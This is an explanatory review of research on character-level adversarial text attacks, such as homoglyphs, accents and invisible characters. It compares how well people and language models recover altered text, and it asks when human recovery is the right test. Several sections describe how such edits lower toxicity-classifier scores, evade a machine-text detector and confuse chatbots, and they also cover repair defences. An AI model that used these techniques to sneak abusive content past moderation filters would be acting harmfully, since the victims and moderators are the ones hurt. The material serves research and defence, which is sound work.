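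People were more bothered when TextFooler had altered a name, and the average rating rose to 3.12. In one review, the writer complained about importing cables "from the us and china", and the attack replaced "china" with "porcelain".

The researchers coloured the changed words in both versions, so these ratings don't measure whether readers notice the changes. The ratings are also rather subjective. When three workers rated the same pair of customer reviews, all three agreed only 7% of the time.

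Replacing more of a text doesn't necessarily make it fit the events it describes less well. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants read a summary of the events behind a statement and judged how realistic the statement was. Deceptive statements averaged 3.89 for realism. Versions rewritten to fool people or a lie-detecting model averaged 3.83 and 3.85, differences that could easily be due to chance. But participants compared each statement with a summary, so they could have missed changes to details the summary left out.

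### What carries over to look-alike characters

The label results for word swaps probably overstate how much look-alike characters change readers' judgments, because a substitute word has its own meaning, while "grêat" is still "great". A look-alike that turns one word into another, such as "hear" into "bear", can change the meaning too.

The suspicion results don't transfer to accents either. A swapped word consists of ordinary letters, so readers have to understand the sentence before they can find the word odd. In the survey, people suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". Accents can make a sentence look strange before anyone has read it, even when its meaning is perfectly clear.

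Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks because they considered them "easily detectable by humans". They didn't test this assumption, which is plausible for accents and typos but wrong for a Cyrillic "а" that looks exactly like the Latin one.

Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) tested look-alike characters in *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*. They compared six programs that edit sentences, including a mild version of VIPER that swapped one to three characters per sentence and favoured close look-alikes, such as "1" for "l". The sentences came from scientific abstracts and Reddit posts. Six native English speakers who worked in AI research made 14,400 judgements in all.

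In one task, the judges saw an original sentence and two edited versions and chose the version that better preserved its meaning. VIPER did best of the six programs, winning 79% of its comparisons on abstracts and 88% on Reddit posts.

In the other task, the judges saw two versions of a sentence within the surrounding text and chose the one that read more like a machine had altered it. Sometimes one of the two was the untouched original, which wasn't labeled. When the original was paired with VIPER's version, the judges almost always picked VIPER's as the altered one. They picked the original in 0% of these comparisons on abstracts and 1% on Reddit posts. The design implies about 170 such comparisons for each kind of text, so the judges were fooled once or twice at most.

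Sentences translated into Portuguese and back showed the opposite pattern. They preserved the meaning less well, winning 55% and 57% of their comparisons, but the fluent rewriting hid the editing better. When judges compared them with the originals, they picked the translated version as the less altered one 21% of the time for abstracts and 10% for Reddit posts.

People can tell which of two versions of a sentence is altered even when it has only one to three look-alike characters in 20 to 25 words. This is easier than noticing the characters in ordinary reading, because the judges knew that at least one version was machine-edited and could compare the two. A stricter test would show people a single sentence, ask what it means, and only then ask whether anything looked odd.

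### "Imperceptible" without any participants

Boucher and colleagues call their attacks imperceptible, but *Bad Characters* reports no test on people. They infer from how software displays the text that readers won't notice the changes.

If the altered text and the original are displayed identically, readers cannot tell them apart by looking. This applies to invisible characters, as long as the software displays them as intended.

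It is less certain whether readers notice homoglyphs, because only a test on readers can show whether a visible difference is too subtle to notice. Boucher and colleagues took their homoglyphs from a Unicode list of characters that are meant to share a shape. They used one font, GNU Unifont, to decide what counts as visible. This font covers an unusually large part of Unicode.

One of the paper's results suggests that some of the homoglyphs looked different from the letters they replaced. As a defence, the researchers rendered the altered sentences in Unifont and used a text-recognition program to read the images. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, but only most of those that used homoglyphs. The program would have read identical images identically, so some of the homoglyphs must have differed from the original letters. The differences may have been too small for a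 person to see, but the paper has no evidence either way.

### People who looked for homoglyphs

A few pixels can make a difference to people. Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019) built *ShamFinder*, a tool that finds look-alike web addresses. To decide which characters to count as look-alikes, they showed Mechanical Turk workers pairs of single characters, also in Unifont, and asked them to rate each pair from 1 ("very distinct") to 5 ("very confusing").

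When the 32-by-32-pixel images of two characters differed by four pixels, the average rating was 3.57 and the typical answer was "confusing". At five pixels, the average fell to 2.57 and the typical answer was "distinct". The drop may partly reflect which 20 pairs the researchers happened to sample at each level. In a second test, workers rated some pairs from Unicode's official list of confusable characters as "very distinct". That list is broader than the one Boucher and colleagues used, so the result isn't direct evidence against theirs.

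These workers compared two isolated characters side by side. A reader who sees one of those characters in the middle of a word has nothing to compare it with and is probably much less likely to notice the change.

Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) ran a test closer to real use in *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*. They asked 2,067 internet users in Japan whether each of 18 web addresses was safe and why, showing each person one version of each address. The reasons matter because many people rejected a fake address without spotting the fake character.

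| Address shown | Visible difference from the real one | Called safe | Rejected for a valid reason | Rejected for a wrong or unclear reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazon.com, with a homoglyph | None | 68.3% | 0% | 31.7% |
| paypal.com, with a homoglyph | None | 36.6% | 0% | 63.4% |
| paypâl.com | Circumflex | 8.3% | 17.1% | 74.6% |
| expedîa.com | Circumflex | 11.8% | 16.5% | 71.7% |
| wikipédia.org | Acute accent | 17.1% | 14.3% | 68.6% |
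| goole.co.jp | Missing "g" | 31.4% | 8.1% | 60.5% |

None of the 2,067 participants gave a valid reason for rejecting a homoglyph that looked identical to the real letter. This is unsurprising, and it supports the inference that *Bad Characters* makes from identical rendering.

The figures for accents are harder to interpret. More than 90% of participants rejected paypâl.com, but they rejected almost anything unfamiliar, and 93.6% rejected vi-vn.facebook.com, a genuine address. Only 17.1% pointed to a valid problem with paypâl.com. This surely underestimates how many noticed the circumflex, since it leaves out everyone who wrote something like "I have a feeling".

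The two PayPal addresses make a better comparison because they differ visibly only in the circumflex. It cut the share of people who called the address safe from 36.6% to 8.3%. If everyone who distrusted the plain version also distrusted the accented one, the circumflex put off about three quarters of the people who would have trusted the plain one. So most people seem to notice a single accent in a short, familiar name when they are checking it for safety, but some don't.

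### One sentence with accents and with Cyrillic letters

The noon sentence from the beginning has six accented letters:

> Thê mêeting stârtŝ at nôôn.

Readers can see the letter and the mark separately, so they can easily restore the sentence and can also easily tell that it was altered.

More changes make a sentence harder to restore exactly but make the tampering easier to notice, because a reader has to get every changed letter right to restore the sentence and spot only one to notice the tampering. Suppose a reader has a 1% chance of misreading each accented letter and a 50% chance of overlooking its accent (made-up numbers), independently for each letter. With six accented letters, the reader would get them all right 94% of the time (0.99⁶) and notice at least one accent 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). With twelve, the reader would get them all right 89% of the time and notice at least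 one accent more than 99.9% of the time.

In the next version, the same six letters are Cyrillic homoglyphs:

> Thе mеeting stаrtѕ at nооn.

This version has the same edit distance from the original as the accented one. People should restore it at least as well, since they would be copying what looks like a normal sentence. In most fonts, hardly anyone would notice the change, while almost everyone notices the accents. A recovery experiment could still give both sentences an error rate near zero.

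### Fonts and screens

Whether readers can spot a homoglyph depends on the device as well as the character. Boucher and colleagues point out that font designers don't have to give two characters the same shape, even if both stand for the same letter in their own alphabets. If a font has no Cyrillic letters, the software may display them in another font, and a slightly heavier Cyrillic "а" can then stand out in a line of Latin text. If no available font has the character, the reader usually sees an empty box or a question mark.

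Whether readers can spot the fake address paypaI.com, which uses no foreign letters, depends partly on the font. In many fonts without serifs, the capital "I" looks just like a small "l", but in most fonts with serifs, the two are easy to tell apart. Some browsers also convert addresses to small letters, which exposes the fake as "paypai.com".

Browsers also guard against mixed alphabets. If someone opens a version of paypal.com with two Cyrillic letters, most browsers display it as "xn--pypl-53dc.com". The same address may look normal in an email, where the reader decides whether to click on it.

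Ordinary messages often have no such protection. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a check in which homoglyphs and invisible characters survived being sent as text messages and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. Nearly all smartphones run one of those two systems, so an attacker who uses common homoglyphs can expect most recipients to see nothing unusual. Accents survive just as easily, but recipients can see them on any screen.

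## How machines do on text that people can read

Eger and colleagues trained their 2019 models on clean text and tested them on text that VIPER had altered. The models had to work out pronunciations, label each word's part of speech, group words into phrases ("chunking") and detect toxic comments. Those models are obsolete, but later papers still cite the results as evidence that machines fail on altered text that people can still read.

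Each task has its own scoring scale, so the team reported relative performance:

> s*(p) = s(p) ÷ s(0)

Here s(p) is the model's score at perturbation level p and s(0) is its score on clean text. A tagger that labels 95% of clean words correctly and 57% of perturbed ones has a relative performance of 60%. With substitutes from DCES, the results were as follows:

| Task | What the score measures | Result |
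|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | Inverse of the edit distance from the correct pronunciation | 40% loss at p = 0.1 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Share of words with the correct label | Below 60% of the clean score at p = 0.4 |
| Chunking | F1 | Larger losses than in tagging |
| Toxic comments | How well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones | 30% loss, but only at p = 0.9 |

The tagging result covers three different taggers, so it doesn't come from one badly built model. At p = 0.4, only about one five-letter word in thirteen stays unchanged, and the taggers had to label the rest from spellings they had probably never seen.

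### Why these scores don't compare with a human error rate

The "below 60%" figure is not directly comparable with the 93% of characters that people recovered, because the readers restored characters while the models mostly labelled words or comments.

Guessing also gives different scores on different tasks. For toxic comments, the score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If the score on unaltered text were 0.97 (a made-up figure), a 30% loss would lower it to 0.68 and remove about 62% of the model's advantage over guessing, even though 30% looks mild next to the losses on the other tasks.

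The pronunciation score exaggerates in the other direction. Because it is the inverse of the edit distance, a 40% loss means that the number of mistakes rose by two thirds. If we scored people this way, and their error rate rose from 1% on clean text to 7% on perturbed text, their score would fall to 1/7 of its clean value, a loss of 86%, which is far worse than the pronunciation model's loss at p = 0.1.

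The 2019 results therefore show that models lost much of their ability on text that people could still restore. They don't measure the gap between people and models, which would require giving both the same task.

### Two kinds of damage that looked the same to a model

People found ECES much easier than DCES, but the models' scores fell almost identically under both, probably because of how the models represented characters. They learned a separate list of numbers for each of the first 30,000 Unicode characters, and these numbers contained almost no information about shape. The characters whose numbers were closest to those for "A" were mostly Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Apart from a few common cases such as "é", an accented letter was probably no closer to the plain letter than a much stranger substitute was.

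Eger and colleagues checked this by measuring whether the model's representation of a sentence was closer to that of its perturbed version or to that of a random clean sentence. With DCES, the perturbed version was closer in only 38% of cases at p = 0.4 and 4% at p = 0.8. When the model received pictures of the characters instead, the perturbed version was closer in 81% and 42% of cases, respectively.

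The effect also depended on which words were changed. In one abusive comment, the model's total toxicity score dropped from 3.29 to 0.11 when VIPER altered the words that made it abusive. In another, adding an accent to "he" made almost no difference. DCES at p = 0.1 lowered the score of about a quarter of the toxic comments, and in 55% of those cases it had altered a word on a list of 20 offensive words. Someone who altered only the insults could presumably lower the scores more with fewer changes.

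### Undoing the changes

The same paper tests several defences. One was to perturb the training text at p = 0.2, which raised relative performance on chunking by 17 percentage points at p = 0.5. Another was to represent characters as images, which helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly hurt tagging and chunking. The two worked better together, raising tagging by about 20 points at p = 0.5, compared with 12 for perturbing the training text alone.

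The simplest defence repaired the text without changing the model. A program replaced each unusual character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark whose picture was most similar, turning "ê" into "e". After this repair, the models scored almost as well on ECES text as on clean text at every perturbation level.

For the abusive comment whose score had dropped to 0.11, the repair program brought the ECES version back to 3.57, the same score as the clean version, but brought the DCES version back only to 1.69. On DCES text in general, combining training and pictures worked better than the repair program for every task except toxic comments, but chunking still scored below 60% of its clean score at p = 0.9.

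So the changes that were easiest for people to read were also the easiest to reverse, because an accented letter still contains the plain letter. A reader can ignore the mark, and a program that compares pictures finds the plain letter as the nearest match. ECES also uses only one substitute per letter, so anyone who knows the scheme can undo it with a table of 52 entries.

DCES may be easier to reverse than these results suggest. It chooses substitutes by their Unicode descriptions, so a defender could look up a character's description and find the original letter there, even for the Cyrillic "и". Eger and colleagues didn't test this, because they matched pictures of characters instead.

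The program's repairs also slightly lowered scores on clean text, because ordinary English contains some foreign characters. The drop would be larger in a language that uses accents to distinguish words. In French, removing them turns both "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin) into "peche". A platform with users worldwide can't simply strip every mark, although it could give its filter both the original and the stripped version of a comment.

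By 2023, some software routinely removed accents. Seth and colleagues tested Detoxify, a toxicity classifier built on the language model BERT, on 2,000 comments. ECES had a negligible effect because BERT's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, removed nearly all the accents before the model processed the text, turning "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". In 2019, Eger and colleagues had called ECES and one other source ideal for attacks because people read them so well.

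Seth and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to restore 1,000 words from LEGIT that annotators had called legible. They gave it four worked examples and accepted any answer with the right stem, such as "meetings" for "meeting". GPT-3 did worse on these words than on DCES versions of the same words. LEGIT changes to a small share of the letters lowered its accuracy about as much as DCES changes to all of them. But the annotators only judged whether they could read the words, so the test compares GPT-3's typed answers with people's opinions of legibility.

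### GPT-4 against five readers

Moffett and Dhingra (2025) gave people and models the same task in *Close or Cloze?*. Their data set, Ad-Word, contains 7,911 words and about 326,000 damaged versions of them, made by nine attacks in three groups: phonetic respellings, typos and look-alike characters. The look-alikes come from DCES, ICES and LEGIT, but not from ECES.

Five people from the researchers' university, all proficient in English, each typed their guesses for 500 damaged words in a spreadsheet. The models received the same kind of words as text, without a surrounding sentence. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. Without any worked examples, the models did as follows:

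| | Look-alike characters | Typos | Phonetic respelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five readers | 63.2% | 56.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | 66.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 62.2% | 59.9% | 69.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 54.5% | 56.0% | 73.5% |
| Falcon-40B | 42.3% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40.3% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 9.2% | 26.2% | 34.9% |
| Aspell, an ordinary spellchecker | 37.9% | 47.2% | 65.8% |

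GPT-4 scored 11.3 points higher than the readers on look-alike characters, the kind of damage that models were expected to handle worst. The models with downloadable weights scored 20.9 to 54 points lower than the readers, and most did worse than the spellchecker. All of these models are old now, so the table is weaker evidence that downloadable models are still behind readers than that machines had caught up with readers by 2023.

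The readers' 63.2% is compatible with the higher figure of 93% from 2019. Someone who reads each character correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, will get a six-letter word entirely right 65% of the time (0.93⁶). The Ad-Word readers also had no sentence to help them.

ICES look-alikes were the hardest for both people and models, followed by those from LEGIT and then DCES. In 2019, models did equally badly on text that people found easy and text they found harder, so the later models' mistakes seem to follow human difficulty more closely. The ranking also counts somewhat against Seth and colleagues' impression that DCES produces less readable text than their own method, although the two may differ in how much they damage the text.

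GPT-4's lead over people is less certain than it appears in the table. Moffett and Dhingra note that people sometimes misspell a word they have recognised, which counts as a failure. The five readers also worked through hundreds of words in a row with no time limit, which could have made their scores too low or too high. The companies that run GPT-4 and PaLM 2 may also clean up unusual characters before the text reaches the model. If so, part of the models' success would come from a repair step like the one from 2019, though this makes no difference to someone trying to get past a filter.

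ByT5, a much smaller model that processes text as raw bytes, did even better after training on the same three attacks, restoring 78.9% of the look-alike words. When trained only on typos and phonetic respellings, it restored 22.3%. BERT-Defense had likewise matched crowdworkers only in the version whose developers knew the attacks in advance. GPT-4 did well without such preparation, and 50 worked examples of look-alikes improved its score by less than a point.

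Context helped the weaker models, as it helps people. Moffett and Dhingra damaged one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers. Llama-2-13B restored 57% of the words with look-alike characters when it saw only the word, and about 74% when it saw the whole abstract. With the abstract, it restored only half of the words it had missed without context. No people took this version of the test, so we can't tell whether context would have helped readers more than it helped the model.

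The researchers also tried the attacks on hateful, offensive and toxic comments. Look-alike characters in half of the words lowered Mistral-7B's average score from 0.80 to 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5). When ByT5 first repaired every word with unusual characters, the score rose to 0.77. The repair recovered 80% of the lost score, even though these look-alikes are harder to reverse than ECES accents.

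### Invisible characters and homoglyphs

If the changes that people read most easily are also the easiest to reverse, invisible characters should be the extreme case. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* tests a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The method inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every character in the question, including spaces. The question looks normal to the student, but at least half the characters in the copied text are noise.

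Here are the shares of school-level maths problems that some of the models solved:

| Model | Clean | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Models differ widely. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved seven in ten problems when three quarters of the characters were noise, while Llama-3.1-70B nearly always failed with one insertion per character.

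Splitting words into single characters without adding noise lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 95.6% to 93.0%, so the splitting was not the main problem. When the text had one insertion per character, an instruction to remove the meaningless characters raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

A student could even restore the question exactly with a few lines of code that delete the invisible characters. The method therefore works only on people who don't know about it or don't bother to remove the characters. That may be enough to discourage casual cheating, but a platform that filters comments can delete such characters from every comment.

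Many systems evidently don't take such precautions. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) attacked a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Replacing 20% of the characters with homoglyphs cut its detection rate from 100% to 59%. About 15 replacements per text were enough for 13% of the samples to evade detection. Replacing more than 20% of the characters barely lowered the rate further, so the detector still caught most of the texts.

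Chatbots are harder to fool this way, because the popular ones recognise many homoglyphs. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* therefore tested chatbots on individual characters and used those they couldn't identify, which for Gemini included a variant of "7". Digits are good characters to replace because a chatbot can't guess them from the rest of the problem, though a reader can't either.

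### Models that look at the text

A model that receives text as an image can in principle detect that "ê" looks like "e". *See the Text* compares two versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One version receives the questions as ordinary text and the other receives them as images. Under ECES at p = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the image version lost less accuracy than the text version.

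Comparing the drops in score somewhat favors the picture version, because it started closer to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It scored 52.5% on clean questions, while the text version scored 61.9%. The picture version's smaller drop is still consistent with the idea that seeing shapes helps, but it would be fairer to compare how many perturbed questions each version answered correctly.

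Models that read images can also correct too much. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems to copy out pages in which about 5% of the characters had been altered. The correct answer was the altered spelling, so a system that saw "stsndord" and wrote "standard" made a mistake. On English pages with look-alike letters, the word error rate rose by 0.23 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash, 1.98 for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.77 for InternVL3.5-4B. It rose by 0.72 points for Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition program.

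In another condition, the researchers shuffled the inner letters of words. OlmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents, silently restored the original word in 58.6% of cases and Qwen3.5-4B in 27.4%, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. These corrections count as errors in a copying test, because a program that transcribes legal documents, for example, should keep the spelling as it appears. They would be correct in a recovery task, such as filtering disguised insults.

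*When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) reports a similar split for words in images with letters swapped for others of similar shape, such as "h" for "b". The models copied 53.0% of the words as printed and changed 41.8% to the usual spelling. The remaining 5.2% of answers matched neither spelling.

Like some of the crowdworkers in 2021, a model can also restore an altered word to the wrong real word, which leaves no sign of the mistake. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), the text-reading model DeepSeek-OCR correctly turned "ayreadl" into "already" but turned "eepetadr" into "expected" instead of "repeated". One crowdworker similarly read "audit" as "dubai".

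People still have their clearest advantage on a different kind of damage, in which words or characters are cut up and recombined. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut 100 eight-letter words in half and printed the halves on top of each other, one in red and one in green, so that "hard" and "ware", for example, overlapped. Even when the prompt described the trick, the best model, GPT-5, got no more than 20% of the words right. The researchers also spliced together parts of the characters in 100 Chinese idioms, and no model restored more than about 5% of these exactly. Ten native readers reportedly got everything right in both tests.

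The gap is large, but a human score of exactly 100% is doubtful. The 2019 annotators made copying errors even on clean sentences, and although single words are easier to type, an occasional slip in 100 of them would still be likely. The test also provides little evidence about look-alike characters, since every letter in the overlapping words was ordinary. The damage may again be easy to undo, because a program that separates the red parts of the image from the green ones should recover both halves.

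Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, apply the same idea to homework by turning assignments into images with altered spacing, faded letters, stripes and specks of noise. On nine university assignments, Tesseract's character error rate rose from 2.3% to 100%. The rate for EasyOCR, another text-recognition program, rose from 6.9% to 55.9%. The newer model GOT-OCR2 was less affected. Its character error rate rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, but its word error rate fell slightly, from 63.3% to 61.9%.

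In July 2026, Salaun and colleagues gave ChatGPT the output of these text-recognition programs to see whether the chatbot could still do the homework. They didn't give it the images, although a student could upload a screenshot. The results therefore measure how well the disguise works against someone who uses a separate text-recognition program first, not whether a current model can read the disguised page.

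### Text that models can read and people can't

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) produced text that models can read better than people can, contrary to the usual assumption that people can read anything models can. They told Gemini 3.1 Pro to compress long documents for another model, even if people couldn't follow the result. The output mixed languages and used abbreviations, logical symbols and emoji. For example, a court judgment became a few dozen lines of clipped English, Chinese legal terms and arrows.

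The team then asked three multiple-choice questions about each of ten documents. Paid university students found the compressed versions harder than the originals and answered fewer questions correctly from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high, and other models could read the compressed text too. In a separate test with 214 questions, a DeepSeek model answered 94.4% correctly from the originals and 90.2% from versions that GPT-5.4 had compressed.

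Thirty questions are too few to measure the gap precisely, and few students can read every language the compressor might use. The compression also changed the wording itself, so this was not an attack with look-alike characters. But the result shows that a model's success on strange-looking text is no evidence that people can read it.

### Readability taken on trust

Several of the recent papers test only models, without checking that people can read the altered text. How reasonable this is depends on how the text was changed. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* has no human test, but if the software hides the inserted characters, students see the original question and there is little to test. *See the Text* has no human test either, but it uses ECES, and people restored ECES text almost perfectly in 2019.

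The assumption that people can still read the altered text is weaker when it comes from work on other kinds of changes. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that typos and similar changes can hurt models "despite remaining easy for humans to interpret", and cite two papers from 2018 and 2019. Seth and colleagues had cited both as examples of work that relies on intuition about what people can read.

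Chan and colleagues then test GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 on much heavier damage. In one condition, they replace up to half of all characters with random letters, digits and punctuation marks. At that level, the noon sentence might look like this:

> T7e mQeLi?gZ4tRrKs,aB n8oX!

The researchers wanted to trace how damage spreads inside a model, and they don't claim that people could read the altered text. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-2's output differed from its output on clean text by 0.54 when 5% of the characters were replaced and by 0.93 when 50% were. Most people could probably still read the text at 5%, so a failure there may be specific to machines, but at 50% they might do no better than the model.

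## When human recovery is the right test of a text attack

Researchers who show that people can restore an altered text usually want to draw a conclusion about a model. Their argument has four steps:

1. A text attack should make a model fail while barely affecting people.
2. A recovery task measures how much the attack affects people.
3. People recover nearly all of the text.
4. So the attack is valid, and the model is at fault.

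Eger and colleagues write that people "reliably recover" visually perturbed text while models sometimes fail badly, so visual attacks "can have maximum impact". They propose building models that take account of what characters look like.

The first step is vague, because "barely affecting people" could mean that readers get the same meaning, read at their usual speed or notice nothing. A recovery task comes close to measuring whether readers get the same meaning, but it provides little evidence about their speed or what they notice. An annotator who restores a sentence perfectly may have spent a minute on it and seen every accent.

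How well people recover text depends on the task. The 2019 annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters in news sentences, but Moffett and Dhingra's readers restored only about 63% of single words containing look-alike characters.

The last step concludes both that the model has a weakness and that the attack is valid, but these conclusions need different evidence. The model has a weakness if it gets the answer wrong when the right answer hasn't changed, even if no one would ever exploit that weakness. Whether the attack is valid depends on what the attacker needs. Morris and colleagues write that misspellings preserve the meaning as long as readers can correct them, which is roughly what a recovery task tests. But they treat suspicion, grammar and the amount of change as separate constraints, and high recovery doesn't show that an attack meets any of them.

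### What attackers have to achieve

Gilmer and colleagues describe five kinds of constraint on an attacker, mostly with examples from outside text:

| Constraint | What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Alter a given input so that nobody can tell it from the original | None that they found convincing |
| Content-preserving | Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a particular boxing match |
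| Non-suspicious | Produce anything that looks real to a person | Getting a disguised face past a camera and guards |
| Content-constrained | Produce anything that delivers a certain kind of content | Sending spam |
| Unconstrained | Produce anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

They acknowledge that a less visible change may benefit attackers, for instance because it is easier to deny or works for longer before anyone detects it. But an attacker who can't make the change invisible may still succeed with a visible one.

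VIPER starts from a given sentence, so it suits people who need to get particular words across, such as a specific insult. Spammers, by contrast, can write a different advertisement if a filter catches the first one.

Attackers also prefer easy methods. Researchers have designed subtle changes to stop signs that might fool self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier. Look-alike characters are easy to use, since anyone can type a zero for an "o". By contrast, Eger and Benz consider attacks that swap words for synonyms implausible on social media, because users would need to know a model's training data or inner workings, or have unlimited access to its predictions.

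### Readers the attacker wants to reach

Someone who posts a disguised insult needs the victim to understand it, but it doesn't matter if the victim sees at once that the letters are odd. A recovery task is a sensible test here because it measures whether people can read the text.

Readers differ in how much effort they will make. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegal PDF and don't care that somebody has altered it, as long as they can understand it. Such readers resemble annotators who have agreed to decipher sentences. People who receive spam have no such motive, and many will delete a message that takes three times as long to read as usual. For spam, the useful figure is how many recipients understand the text in the second or two they give it. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 recovery experiment measured this.

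Eger and colleagues also mention a benign use for VIPER, which could suggest spellings that help people protect their privacy or avoid censorship. A friend who receives such a message will probably be willing to decipher it, so recovery is a good test if the censor is a program. If the censor also employs people, they can read the message as easily as the friend can.

### Readers who check the text

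When a person checks the text, high recovery may work against the attacker. A moderator can read an insult written with accents as easily as the victim can, and the accents suggest that the writer was trying to evade the filter, so the moderator is more likely to delete the comment. The attacker may still be satisfied if the victim sees it first.

In other cases, readers must believe that the text is ordinary, and a recovery task doesn't measure whether they find it suspicious. A student who hands in a plagiarised essay has to get it past both a plagiarism checker and a teacher. A fake review has to convince customers, but in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people suspected most of the reviews that programs had altered.

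Stricter requirements can make an attack much less successful. Morris and colleagues tightened the rules of the word-swapping attack TextFooler by requiring closer matches in meaning and using a grammar checker. People found that the resulting changes preserved meaning better and were less noticeable, but the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Unlike accents, Cyrillic homoglyphs can avoid this trade-off.

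The intended recipient of a text can also be the person who checks it. A fraudulent email that claims to come from a bank must be readable and look genuine, so a few strange letters could make it fail. Strange letters probably matter less in a blackmail email, which doesn't need to look professional.

### Text that nobody reads

Sometimes software acts on a text before any person reads it, as when a program ranks job applications. An attacker then has no reader to inform or deceive, but researchers still need people to judge what the right answer is. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence to Sequence Models* (2019) explains that in machine translation, a different translation reveals a weakness only if the input hasn't changed so much that its translation should change too. If a look-alike character turns "hear" into "bear", a program that translates "bear" has not made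 a mistake.

A recovery task suits this purpose well. How fast people read doesn't matter, so it makes sense to recruit careful, fluent readers and give them plenty of time, much as the 2019 experiment did.

Even when readers can recover the original text perfectly, a change to it may alter the correct answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Similarly, a spellchecker is right to flag "nôôn", although any reader can restore it to "noon".

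### Must the change be imperceptible?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) requires that people not easily notice an attack, but it uses automatic measures because human tests are slow and expensive. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), argues that attacks that produce invalid words are unlikely to work on real systems because people and grammar checkers easily spot those words. The survey accepts such attacks only as a way to make models more robust. By either standard, a sentence full of accents is a poor attack even if everyone can recover the original.

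In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that much earlier work pursued methods impractical for real attackers, and that security researchers should start with real attackers' goals and test attacks on tasks where security is at stake. They count an altered text as valid if it preserves the harmful meaning. In their experiments, a simple method based on rules of thumb did better overall than attacks from the research literature.

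Dyrmishi and colleagues want human perception to be a "first-class success criterion". They require an altered text to be valid (people give it the same label as the original) and natural (people think a person wrote it). In one of their examples, an attack introduced the name "Donald Hobo" into a fake news story. The story might get past a detector, but few readers would believe it.

The naturalness requirement is convincing for fake news, which has to be believed to work, but much less so for hate speech, because an insult can hurt even if the victim knows the writer disguised it. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation, and they make an exception for systems that neither involve nor affect people. Their position is therefore closer to that of Chen and colleagues than it first appears. Requiring every attack to be imperceptible is too strict,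 since it would exclude many disguised insults that work as their writers intended.

### What people actually write

A legible attack can still be unrealistic if nobody would write that way. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts, including tweets, Reddit posts and news comments. People had used capitals to make a point ("democRATs"), added hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), repeated letters ("diiirty") and spelled words as they sound ("republikan").

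The researchers then generated altered versions of offensive words and checked how many appeared in real comments. They compared their collection with VIPER and two other attacks: DeepWordBug, which they describe as using homoglyphs, and TextBugger, which mostly imitates typing and spelling mistakes.

| Source of the altered words | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from people's writing | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
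| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

The Reddit test covered only five words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. The collected spellings also had an advantage in both tests, because they came from similar kinds of writing. A program that can put accents on any combination of letters will generate many spellings that nobody has used. Even so, 25 out of 19,000 is very few, which suggests that people rarely disguise offensive words the way VIPER does, although they might have no trouble reading the results.

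In the human evaluation, Mechanical Turk workers and professional annotators saw a toxic comment and two altered versions of it, one using the collected spellings and one made by TextBugger. They chose which version better preserved the meaning and which a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the collected spellings averaged 0.82 among the workers and 0.75 among the annotators for preserving meaning, and 0.71 and 0.70 for seeming human-written.

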